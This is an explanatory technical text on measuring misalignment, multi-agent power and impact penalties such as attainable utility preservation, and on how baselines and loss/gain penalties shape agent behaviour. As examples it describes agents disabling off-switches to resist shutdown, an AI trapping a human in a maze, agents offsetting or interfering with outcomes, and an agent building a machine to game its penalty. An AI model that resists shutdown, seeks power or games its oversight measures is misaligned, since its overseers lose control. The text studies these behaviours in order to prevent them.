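The size of the misalignment gap also doesn't show whether cooperation would help. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Their combined reward is always 0, so they can't both gain by cooperating. The rewards from their favourite outcomes add up to 2, so the gap is 2, the same as in the corridor game, where both robots could gain by cooperating.

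The misalignment gap can depend mostly on outcomes that nobody would choose. Suppose robot B gains the option of dismantling itself for parts, which gives A 100 and takes 100 from B. B will never do this, and the robots will behave as before. But A's favourite outcome is now worth 100, so the gap rises from 2 to 99.

This measure also depends on the units of reward. If we multiply all of B's rewards by 10, neither robot's incentives change, but the highest combined reward is now 30, from the outcome in which A tidies and B skips, and the gap is 3. The post does not claim to have found "the one true alignment metric".

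The post also considers covariance, which is positive if the players' rewards tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. If both robots toss a coin to decide whether to tidy, the covariance of their rewards is −1. If both always skip, it is 0, because the rewards never vary. The robots' interests do not change between the two cases, so covariance depends on what the players happen to do.

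To measure how well one player treats another, we can reuse the ratio behind proportional regret. We hold A's action fixed and calculate where A's reward falls between the worst and best that B could have given it. B scores 1 for tidying and 0 for skipping. Only A's reward enters the calculation, so we don't have to compare the two robots' units, but the score also contains no information about B's incentives. A robot that tidies because of a bug scores as well as one whose goal is to help.

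### Power when other agents are acting

An agent's power (its average attainable utility across many goals) depends on what other agents do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) gives the example of a team project, where what you can achieve depends greatly on whether your teammates follow your every instruction, sabotage you, or pursue their own aims.

Stavrianos defines a player's power by holding everyone else's strategy fixed, finding the highest reward the player could expect for each goal it might have, and averaging these rewards over the goals. In the formal version, each player privately receives a goal drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and all players act at once. If a player has only one possible goal, as in the corridor game, its power is the reward from its best response.

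The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, so one player can gain only if another loses. Stavrianos proves that the players' total power in these games is at least that number, and equals it exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The proof compares what each player could get with what it actually gets. A player's power is at least its expected reward under its current strategy, because it could keep playing that strategy. The expected rewards add up to the constant, so total power is at least the constant. If any player is making a mistake, its power is higher than its expected reward, and total power exceeds the constant.

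In matching pennies, for example, if both players always show heads, the player who wants a match already gets 1, and the other could get 1 by switching to tails. Their total power is 2, although they can't both win. If each player tosses a fair coin instead, neither can expect more than 0 by changing strategy, so total power falls to 0. Similarly, total power is high in a chess game between two beginners, because an expert could take over either side and win. Turner wrote in the comments that he hadn't believed the theorem at first, because he had expected total power to be constant in these games.

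Total power falls as players improve because when a player stops making mistakes, the others can no longer exploit those mistakes. Stavrianos suggests that as agents become more capable, power becomes scarcer, and gaining it tends to leave someone else with less. The theorem supports this only for constant-sum games. He suspects that players with identical rewards are at the opposite extreme but doesn't prove it, and most real situations lie in between.

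The corridor game is one of those. If both robots tidy, each could get 3 by skipping, so their total power is 6. If both skip, their total power is 2. Here too, total power falls when each robot gives its best response. But the robots' combined reward also falls, from 4 to 2, and unlike in a contest over a fixed prize, both would benefit from a return to tidying.

The measure also depends heavily on the other player. In the example, Robot A's power is 3 if B tidies and 1 if B skips, although A's abilities and goal don't change. As a commenter on the post objected, calculating power this way requires predicting what everyone else will do. Turner had earlier tried assuming that everyone else would act against the player, whatever its goal. That removes the need for a prediction, but it would treat helpful teammates as opponents.

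All these measures compare reward functions. According to a note on Turner's copy of Stavrianos's post, it is a misconception to treat reward functions as an AI's goals, because a reward signal often works more like an adjustable learning rate during training. If a trained system doesn't aim at its reward, the tension between two reward functions may be a poor predictor of whether the systems trained on them will conflict.

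### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a human and a powerful AI that share a small maze. The maze has 31 open cells, and each agent can be in any of them, which gives 961 joint states. They drew random rewards for each agent independently.

For each pair of reward functions, the simulated human first learned its best policy while the AI moved at random. The researchers then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn the best policy against it. They chose this order because they assumed a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. They averaged over many pairs of reward functions to find each agent's power in every joint state. Power ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean the highest possible reward on every later step.

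The correlation between the human's power and the AI's power across all states shows how far the two agents compete for good positions. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always favour the same states, and −1 would mean that states good for one are always bad for the other. The researchers tested short-sighted agents (*γ* = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (*γ* = 0.99). They also ran versions in which the agents couldn't occupy the same cell.

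| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (*γ* = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (*γ* = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation is negative in every case, even though the agents' goals are unrelated and, in the left-hand column, the agents can walk through each other. The human tends to have less power when the AI has more freedom to move. In one comparison between short-sighted agents, the human stays in the same cell, and its power is 0.680 when the AI is beside it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction.

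When the agents can't share a cell, this order reverses (0.640 and 0.651) because an AI in the neighbouring cell blocks the human's way. Short-sighted agents both lose power when they are next to each other, so they share a reason to keep apart, which makes the correlation less negative.

The same rule makes the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and an AI near its entrance can trap the human inside. The AI's power is highest in the states where it can do this, and the human's power there is low. The effect appeared fairly suddenly as the researchers raised *γ* above about 0.9.

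On an open three-by-three grid, the correlation between the human's power and the AI's was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated. The researchers then made the goals more similar by giving both agents the same rewards in a growing share of the samples. The correlation between their powers rose to zero when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. When the goals were identical, the human's power increased as the AI gained freedom, because the AI would use that freedom to get what the human wanted.

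Some of this conflict comes from the design of the experiment. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so an AI with more room to move has more control over the human's reward. The human also never adapts after the AI has learned, whereas a real person would presumably stop walking into a dead end eventually. The results show that unrelated goals can be enough to produce competition, but the figure of 0.2 can't be applied to real people and AI systems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) deals with human limits differently, by including bounded rationality and social norms in its measure of human power. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that conflict can also arise between two people when an AI tries to help only one of them.

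A correlation has no units, so it avoids comparing the size of one agent's rewards with the other's. But it gives every state equal weight, including states the agents would rarely visit, and it doesn't show where the conflict occurs. When the agents can't share a cell, the correlation is −0.45 for both short-sighted and far-sighted agents, even though only the far-sighted AI has learned to trap the human, which happens in a few of the 930 possible states.

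## How attainable utility preservation turns lost options into a penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks a list of auxiliary goals. For each goal, the agent compares how well it could pursue the goal after taking an action with how well it could after doing nothing for one step. The larger the average difference across the goals, the more task reward the agent loses by taking the action.

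### The calculation

The method has five steps.

1. The designer chooses *n* auxiliary goals, which can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, each with a random reward between 0 and 1 in every state.
2. The agent learns the action value Qᵢ(s, a) of every action for every auxiliary goal *i*.
3. For each auxiliary goal, the agent takes the action value of the action it is considering and subtracts the action value of the no-op, written ∅.
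4. It ignores the signs of these differences and averages them. In some versions it then rescales the result.
5. It multiplies the result by the penalty weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward.

Without rescaling, the formula is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then looks for the policy that collects the most R_AUP over time. It never pursues the auxiliary goals, and these don't have to include the goal the designers really wanted. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. A gain in attainable utility is penalized as much as an equal loss, mainly because an agent that could gain without penalty might do so by escaping correction.

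In small worlds the agent can learn all the action values at once with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. After each step, the agent looks up the reward each goal would have given, adds *γ* times that goal's highest action value in the new state, and moves its old estimate towards the total. The agent can use the same experience to learn about every goal, because Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy even while the agent follows another one.

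The agent keeps one more table for R_AUP. The penalty depends on estimates that change as the agent learns, so the reward changes too. Turner and colleagues prove that both the reward and its action values converge with probability 1. The proof holds under the usual conditions for Q-learning, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

### The penalty for going to purple

Suppose the agent is at the centre of the three-state world, with *γ* at 0.9, and can now also wait there, which is the no-op. The auxiliary goals are the purple goal and the green goal. Waiting delays both by a step, so its action value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for each.

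| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Go to purple, exit open | Change | Go to purple, exit removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 8.1 | 9 | +0.9 | 9 | +0.9 |
| Green | 8.1 | 7.29 | −0.81 | 0 | −8.1 |
| Mean absolute change | | | 0.855 | | 4.5 |

The penalty is about five times as large when the agent can't leave purple. The lock therefore matters to an AUP agent, though it didn't matter to an agent that received only the purple reward. If the AUP agent's task is to collect 1 per step in purple, going there is worth 9 − 0.855λ with the exit open and 9 − 4.5λ with the exit removed. Once in purple, it incurs no further penalty, since staying there is now the same as doing nothing. With λ between 2 and about 10.5, the agent enters purple only if it can leave again. Otherwise, it stays at the centre permanently and never does its task.

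### The 2019 and 2020 versions

The formula above comes from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The 2019 version adds up the absolute changes instead of averaging them, and divides the sum by the total action value of doing nothing:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

In the example, the divisor is 8.1 + 8.1 = 16.2. The penalty before weighting is 0.106 with the exit open and 0.556 with it removed. An action that made every auxiliary goal worthless would have an unweighted penalty of 1 in any environment and with any set of non-negative auxiliary rewards.

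The division also cancels the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by 10, the 2019 penalty stays the same, but the 2020 penalty becomes ten times as large and the designer has to divide λ by 10 to compensate. Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards still changes the 2019 penalty. Adding 1 in every state doesn't change the differences but raises the divisor to 36.2, so the penalty with the exit open drops from 0.106 to 0.047. Turner and colleagues offer another divisor, the penalty for some mild action, and prove that neither multiplying the rewards nor adding a constant changes the resulting penalty.

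Neither version corrects an imbalance between the auxiliary goals. If only the purple reward is ten times as large, the purple goal dominates the sum, and the penalty for entering the locked room is just 1.7 times the penalty for entering the open one. Drawing all the auxiliary rewards from the same range prevents the largest imbalances.

The bigger change in 2020 was in how the agent got its auxiliary goals. The 2019 test worlds had dozens of states, few enough to give each one its own random reward. The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die on a grid by simple rules. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to realistically learn to pursue a separate random reward for each.

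The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps while recording what it sees. A neural network learns to compress each view into a single number, which becomes the reward for the only auxiliary goal. For the next million steps, the agent learns action values for this goal. The researchers then freeze those values and train a new policy on R_AUP for 3.9 million steps, while steadily raising the penalty weight λ from 0.001 to 0.1. If the penalty is too large while the agent is still learning its task, the agent may settle for doing nothing.

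A training run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for the same kind of agent without a penalty. The frozen values are a learned approximation of attainable utility, so the penalty will miss any loss they don't reflect.

### Attainable utility distance

When the auxiliary goals are random, the penalty is a sample average, and a different draw of goals would give a different number. In his dissertation, Turner defines the quantity that these averages estimate. The attainable utility distance between two states A and B is

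d(A, B) = the average, over all goals R in a distribution, of |V_R(A) − V_R(B)|.

If an action has random results, its expected attainable utility replaces V_R. The 2020 penalty is then an estimate of λ*γ* times the distance between where the action leads and where the no-op leads. The factor *γ* appears because both results are one step away.

Suppose each goal's reward in purple, the centre and green is a random number between 0 and 1. The distance between the centre and purple is about 0.37 with the exit open and 2.5 with it removed. With λ at 1, the expected penalty for going to purple is 0.33 with the exit open and 2.3 with it removed. These penalties are lower than the 0.855 and 4.5 for the two hand-picked goals because, under most random goals, the agent can collect some reward wherever it is.

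Turner proves that this is a mathematical distance. It is the same in both directions, and the distance between two actions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. It is zero only if the two actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities. So an agent with enough auxiliary goals receives a penalty for every action whose effects differ from those of doing nothing, even if the action is harmless. A useful penalty therefore has to be small for ordinary actions.

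It is small for actions that the agent can quickly reverse. The limit of 1 for states that can reach each other in one step is a special case of a bound that Turner and colleagues prove. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the agent can be certain of getting from either state to the other within *k* steps, no goal's attainable utility differs between them by more than

(1 − *γ*ᵏ)/(1 − *γ*).

At a *γ* of 0.996, the limit is 9.8 for a journey of ten steps, while the largest possible difference between any two states is 250. An irreversible action has no limit below 250. Turner also shows that, for a sufficiently far-sighted agent, an action that removes some of the agent's long-run patterns of behaviour is closer to the no-op than one that removes those and more.

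Power here means attainable utility averaged over the same goals. The distance can't be smaller than the size of the change in power, because the average size of a set of changes is never smaller than the size of their average. An agent that gains or loses a lot of power compared with doing nothing therefore receives a large penalty. It can also receive a penalty without any change in power, because gains and losses cancel out in power but not in the distance. With the two hand-picked goals, going to purple with the exit open raises average action value by only 0.045, but the penalty is 0.855. With the exit removed, the average falls by 3.6 and the penalty is 4.5.

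### How many auxiliary goals are enough

Turner gives a bound on the sampling error for values scaled by (1 − *γ*). If rewards lie between *b* and *c*, the chance that an average over *n* random goals is wrong by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²/(c − b)²).

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a set of 185 goals is enough to bring the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many goals. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so a larger world doesn't need more goals for the same accuracy on this scale.

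The scale is coarse for a far-sighted agent, though. At a *γ* of 0.996, an error of 0.1 is 25 units of raw attainable utility, while an action the agent can undo in one step changes the attainable utility of each goal by at most 1 unit. Guaranteeing an error below 1 raw unit would take about 115,000 goals. With 30 goals, the guaranteed error is 0.25 on the normalized scale, and with one goal the bound gives no guarantee.

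Yet five random goals were enough in one of the 2019 test worlds, and a single learned goal worked in SafeLife. Part of the explanation is that the bound has to cover the worst possible spread of values, and that detecting a large loss is much easier than measuring it. In the three-state world, about 35% of random goals produce the same penalty whether or not purple locks, because an agent pursuing them would stay in purple anyway. The chance that five random goals all miss the lock is therefore about 0.5%.

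Turner and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in larger worlds, where destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once and so affects almost any goal the designer might pick. The bound doesn't apply to SafeLife, because it assumes independent random goals and exact action values, and the SafeLife agent had neither.

### Comparing with the starting state

The formula compares an action with doing nothing for one step, but designers could choose a different baseline. Lindner and colleagues write impact penalties in a general form in which the baseline and the measure of difference are separate choices, and either choice can cause an agent to behave badly.

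The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the agent is penalized for events it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands, which gives it a reason to stop them.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt each time the agent acts, and a hungry customer eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square. Once the customer has eaten, goals that involve the sushi are unattainable, so the agent is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt on its way, which takes no extra steps. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and agents that used an attainable utility penalty with this baseline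 did interfere.

### Comparing with never having acted

The agent stops interfering if it compares the present with how the world would be now if it had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein used a version of this baseline in which nobody ever switches the AI on.

This baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. The agent receives a penalty for that departure on every step after the rescue. Since it has already collected the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty, a behavior called offsetting.

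In the three-state world, suppose the task gives a single reward on arrival in purple, the exit is open, and the baseline is an agent that stayed at the centre. While the agent is in purple, its attainable utility differs from the baseline's by 1 for the purple goal and 0.9 for the green goal. The penalty is the average of these differences, 0.95, on every step until the agent returns to the centre. If it stays in purple forever, the discounted penalties total 9.5.

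### A fresh comparison at every step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which both AUP formulas use, to prevent offsetting. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing for that step, starting from its current state. It receives a penalty of 0.855 for going to purple, none for staying there, and another 0.855 for going back to the centre, because doing nothing would now mean staying in purple. Likewise, an agent that has rescued a vase has no reason to put it back.

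Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about where the conditions for the right goal come from. Comparing with the starting state assumes that the world was already well arranged, while comparing with never having acted assumes that processes already under way will arrange it well. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes, including people, keep adjusting to what the agent does. For example, if somebody puts flowers in the rescued vase, the flowers become part of the agent's next baseline.

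The stepwise baseline also makes learning easier, because the agent can calculate it from the current state alone. To compare with never having acted, the agent would also need to know how much time has passed since it started. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction.

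### Delayed effects and rollouts

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything on that step, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage.

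Attainable utility looks ahead, so it registers the damage at the moment of the drop if nobody can save the vase. But it is calculated as if the agent starts pursuing the auxiliary goal immediately. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase goal loses very little attainable utility, because an agent that cared about the vase could take it off again. The real agent doesn't plan to do this. It lets the vase travel to the end of the belt, and by then the broken vase is part of the baseline.

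Turner and colleagues describe the same problem with an off-switch that shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within the first two steps. Disabling the switch at the first opportunity should carry a large penalty, because the agent would otherwise shut down and be unable to pursue any goal. But an agent trying to stay on could wait one step and disable the switch then. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of at most 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250 at a *γ* of 0.996.

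The remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what happens if the agent does nothing for some time. The agent predicts one rollout in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and another in which it does nothing from the beginning. It compares attainable utility at the end of the two rollouts instead of immediately after the action. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running at the end of one rollout but has shut down by the end of the other, so the penalty is large. In the conveyor belt example, the vase is broken at the end of one rollout and intact at the end of the other.

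In the 2019 experiments, the agents that used rollouts had a perfect model of their world, and the rollouts ended at step 9. The model-free version had no rollouts and disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1. A rollout of fixed length also misses anything that happens after it ends. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the two futures at every later step and give less weight to later differences. A permanent loss that begins *k* steps from now counts for *γ*ᵏ of its full size, so with *γ* at 0.99, a vase that breaks after 100 steps still counts for 37%.

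Rollouts have their own drawback, because they assume the agent never acts again. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an agent considers a jump, the prediction can't include its landing. They suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's current policy. That would judge multi-step plans more fairly, but it would also make a plan look safe when it is safe only if the agent finishes it. Designers who expect to switch the agent off partway through may prefer the rollout that assumes no further action.

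### When the agent ought to undo something

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, but they give it no reason to prevent the effect afterwards. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce that penalty.

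In an example from Vika's post, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and further along the road a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts that it will hit the pedestrian if it takes no further action, so the agent is penalized. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian by default, so driving on adds no penalty, and braking would probably add one. If the baseline were instead that the agent had never acted, the pedestrian would be unharmed in it, and the agent would have a reason to stop.

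The stepwise baseline prevents the agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but for the same reason it gives the agent no incentive to close the door or brake. Whether the agent should offset its earlier actions depends on the task, because saving the vase is the purpose of the rescue, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. No baseline that depends only on time and inaction can account for this difference.

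Vika proposes returning to the baseline in which the agent never acted and using the task reward to protect the task's results. The agent would get a reward on every step that the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for taking it off the belt, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back. If designers can't write such a reward, they could reset the baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. The rescued vase would then be part of the baseline, but an open door would still count against the agent until the next reward.

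Lindner and colleagues have three objections to relying on the task reward. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects that come after the task. Many tasks have no single moment of completion. An agent that keeps collecting reward for a finished task also has a reason to resist being switched off, a behaviour that impact penalties should discourage. They instead propose a causal model of the task in which the agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This approach needs a causal graph of the environment, and they leave open how it would work for tasks without a distinct goal state.

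Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. Within that period, it would have a reason to close the door behind it, but it would have no reason to reverse something it did long ago. Reversing an old change is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that depend on it. However, the agent could still put the vase back within the period, and the comparison would miss effects that appear later.

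### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard of comparison. This is usually true for a cleaning robot, but a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Worse, the stepwise penalty could discourage steering, because its outcome differs so much from a crash.

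Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy, and they consider it an open problem to find one for tasks that need continuous control. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. This makes sense when the baseline begins before the agent has done anything, but less so for the stepwise baseline, since the agent's earlier driving may be the reason a car is about to crash.

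Another option is to replace the no-op with a more sensible default. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty depends on how often an action does harm compared with a reference action, which designers can specify in advance or take from an existing policy. This suits medicine, where the alternative to surgery may be a less invasive treatment rather than no treatment. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simple policy to represent what should normally happen and comparing the agent's actions with it. Either approach could make the car's baseline "follow the road", but the designer then has to supply some knowledge of the task, which the no-op was meant to avoid.

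Turner also warned in the comments against comparing the future with the present. Under that comparison, a running agent would treat shutdown as an enormous loss of attainable utility and would incur a heavy penalty for allowing it.

Chaotic environments pose a final difficulty, because even a small movement eventually changes the weather. An agent that could predict these changes in detail would find that every action leads to a very different world from inaction. Lindner and colleagues argue that it would then either do nothing or need a λ so low that the penalty no longer prevents real damage. They expect the problem to get worse as agents get better at prediction.

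AUP should suffer less from this than a penalty on physical change. Different weather matters only if it makes the auxiliary goals easier or harder, and an agent that can't predict the weather averages over the possibilities when it calculates attainable utility. Lindner and colleagues similarly recommend that impact penalties in general compare the probabilities of different outcomes under action and inaction, rather than two specific futures. That removes differences the agent can't foresee, but an agent that can foresee the weather still needs a measure that treats a hurricane as worse than a light shower.

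## Whether to penalise losses, gains or only the agent's own gains

After choosing a baseline to compare actions with, the designer still has to decide which differences to penalise. The penalty can cover only the abilities that an action destroys, or it can cover new abilities too. For very capable agents, Turner later proposed penalising only increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Each choice leaves the agent free to do something that another would discourage.

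### Two kinds of commitment

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 forum post that introduced AUP, Turner argued for penalising both losses and gains. The post treats every action as a commitment to some part of the space of possible outcomes. Compared with doing nothing, an action can shrink the set of outcomes the agent could still bring about, which Turner calls opportunity cost, or enlarge it, which he calls instrumental convergence. The second term comes from the idea that certain steps, such as getting money or staying switched on, help with almost any final goal.

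A factory robot that turns the last sheet of steel into a crate loses the option of using that steel for something else. If it copies the master key to the building, it gains options. Turner wanted a single measure to cover both. He started from the intuition that bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, removed the word "bad", and concluded that impact is any change in that ability. By this definition, a cure for a disease has a large impact. When a commenter pointed out that large impacts can be desirable, Turner agreed.

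### The "no free attainable utility" theorem

The post backs this up with a theorem. Its utility functions score histories of actions and observations, instead of states as in the setting used so far. The set U contains every computable function that gives a history a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for an empty history. An agent that has shut down observes nothing more, so its attainable utility is 0 for every function. Q_u(h, a) is the expected score for u, according to the agent's own model, if the agent takes action *a* after history *h* and then acts as well as possible for *m* more steps, with no discounting.

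The theorem concerns an agent with utility function u_A:

If Q_{u_A}(h, a) ≠ Q_{u_A}(h, ∅), then there is a different function u in U for which Q_u(h, a) ≠ Q_u(h, ∅).

An action that changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal also changes how well it could achieve some other goal. Turner proves this for the case where the action raises attainable u_A. The agent always controls its own actions, so the improvement must come from a better chance of observing something that u_A scores highly. Attainable value also rises for any other function that scores this observation highly, and at least one such function exists. The argument for a decrease is similar.

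A commenter objected that the proof is incomplete, since the same action might also make a bad observation more likely, and suggested using a function that equals 1 if the agent takes action *a* now and 0 if it does nothing. Halving u_A gives an even shorter proof, because the result is a different function in U whose attainable utility changes whenever that of u_A does.

The "no free attainable utility" theorem is true, but it is weaker than its name suggests, because it holds even if the other goal gains. Only the earlier result about possibilities guarantees that some goal loses at every real choice.

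The theorem supports the modest conclusion that no action can improve the agent's prospects without incurring some penalty, provided the penalty counts changes in both directions and covers every function in U. The 2018 penalty covered every function, with more weight on those that a short program can express. A practical penalty tracks only a short list of goals, and an action can improve the agent's prospects without changing its ability to achieve any of them.

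### Counting only losses

If the designers are mainly worried about smashed machines, it seems natural to count only losses. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, does this for states instead of goals. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there, *γ*ⁿ if the quickest route takes *n* steps, and 0 if there is no route. (In a random world it is the best expected value of *γ*ⁿ.) The penalty compares the current state *s* with the baseline state *s′*:

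d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states. The designer multiplies the result by a weight and subtracts it from the task reward, as in AUP.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to improve on a simpler penalty, which measured only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. The simpler penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after the agent breaks one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more. In one of their test worlds, the agent has to push a box out of its way and can never restore the exact starting position, but pushing the box into a corner rules out many more states than pushing it to the side. Agents with the simpler penalty took the shorter route and left the box in the corner, while those with relative reachability took a longer route and pushed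 it to the side.

Taking the maximum inside the sum also stops gains from cancelling losses. Suppose an agent destroys the sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. Its empowerment, or overall control over the world, could be unchanged. Relative reachability still counts the loss, because the agent can no longer reach the states with sushi in them.

In the three-state world, with *γ* at 0.9 and waiting at the centre as the baseline, an agent that goes to purple ends up one step further from both the centre and green. The penalty is (0.1 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.063. If purple has no exit, the agent can reach neither place and the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. Without discounting, the reversible move would incur no penalty.

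This penalty doesn't limit how many new abilities an agent can acquire. Copying the master key incurs no penalty, provided it doesn't put any other state out of reach. *Towards a New Impact Measure* has an example in which this matters. An agent can occupy any of three squares, and each of three goals gives a score of 1 for being in a particular square. The agent believes there is a 95% chance that a human is about to shut it down. If it disables its off-switch, the attainable utility of all three goals rises from 0 to 1 in the cases where it would have been shut down, an average change of 0.95. All of that change is a gain, so a penalty on losses would be zero.

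Krakovna and colleagues found the same thing when they trained agents in a world with an off-switch. With the baseline of never having acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for both losses and gains left it alone. This held whether the penalty tracked reachable states or attainable utilities, so the difference came from counting gains as well as losses. But the result depends on how the world represents shutdown, and it did not hold in another test world where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending.

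*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a later proposal by Krakovna and several of the same colleagues, replaces the penalty with a reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks. The reward is still meant to discourage losses, since side effects reduce it.

### Counting both directions

AUP penalises the absolute value of each change in attainable utility, so an agent that disables its off-switch incurs a penalty for the gain. In the three-square example, the agent also incurs a small penalty for switching itself off, because in the 5% of cases where nobody was going to shut it down, it loses everything it could have done. Turner describes the combined effect as respect for the expected status quo.

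A penalty on gains does not distinguish welcome gains from unwelcome ones. A commenter on the post observed that an off-switch in a small test world could represent either a supervisor's decision or an ordinary obstacle. The agent should leave it alone in the first case and remove it in the second, but the change in attainable utility is the same in both. Krakovna and colleagues likewise warn that penalising gains can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable changes.

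Their vase experiment shows one way this can go wrong when the baseline is never having acted. An intact vase keeps more states within reach than a broken one, so rescuing the vase counts as a gain. Agents penalised for both gains and losses put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Agents with an undiscounted penalty only on losses left it safe, because the rescue incurred no penalty that they could remove by undoing it.

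*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still penalises both gains and losses when it adapts AUP to other kinds of score, on the grounds that counting only losses could give an agent reasons to manipulate or protect particular capabilities.

### Counting only the agent's own gains

In 2020 Turner proposed a different penalty for agents far more capable than people. He arrived at it by looking for loopholes, starting with AUP with a single auxiliary goal, survival. This goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. Taking over the world would make an agent much harder to switch off, so survival seems a reasonable proxy for power.

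But an agent could build a machine that monitors it and restricts it whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same while its ability to achieve its real task grew without limit. Turner proposed using the task reward R as the auxiliary goal instead. He reasoned that an agent seeks power in order to get more R, and that any increase in its ability to get R would then change the auxiliary measure.

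Three further changes followed. Turner removed the immediate reward from the comparison, since otherwise the agent would incur a penalty merely for doing its job. He divided by the cost of waiting, because a very capable agent may already be close to the best it can achieve, and even a dangerous action might then raise its attainable utility only slightly. Finally, he stopped counting decreases, so that the agent could use up a one-off opportunity or choose a cautious plan without penalty. The result is

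penalty(s, a) = λ × max(V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅), 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)),

where V_R(after a) is the expected attainable utility of R in the state that follows the action. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal and the agent does nothing.

The table applies the three designs to the three-state world, with *γ* at 0.9, *λ* at 1 and the purple goal as the task. The first two columns cover the move from the centre to purple. In the last column, the agent is in the centre and both doors are about to lock, but it can press a button to keep them open. Relative reachability here counts only the three places as states.

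| Design | Go to purple, exit open | Go to purple, exit removed | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (losses) | 0.063 | 0.63 | 0 |
| AUP with purple and green goals (all changes) | 0.855 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Own-goal penalty (own gains) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 |

The rows use different scales, so penalties can only be compared within a row. Relative reachability does not penalise escaping confinement, while AUP heavily penalises both escaping and the locked room. The own-goal penalty for entering purple is the same whether or not the agent can ever leave.

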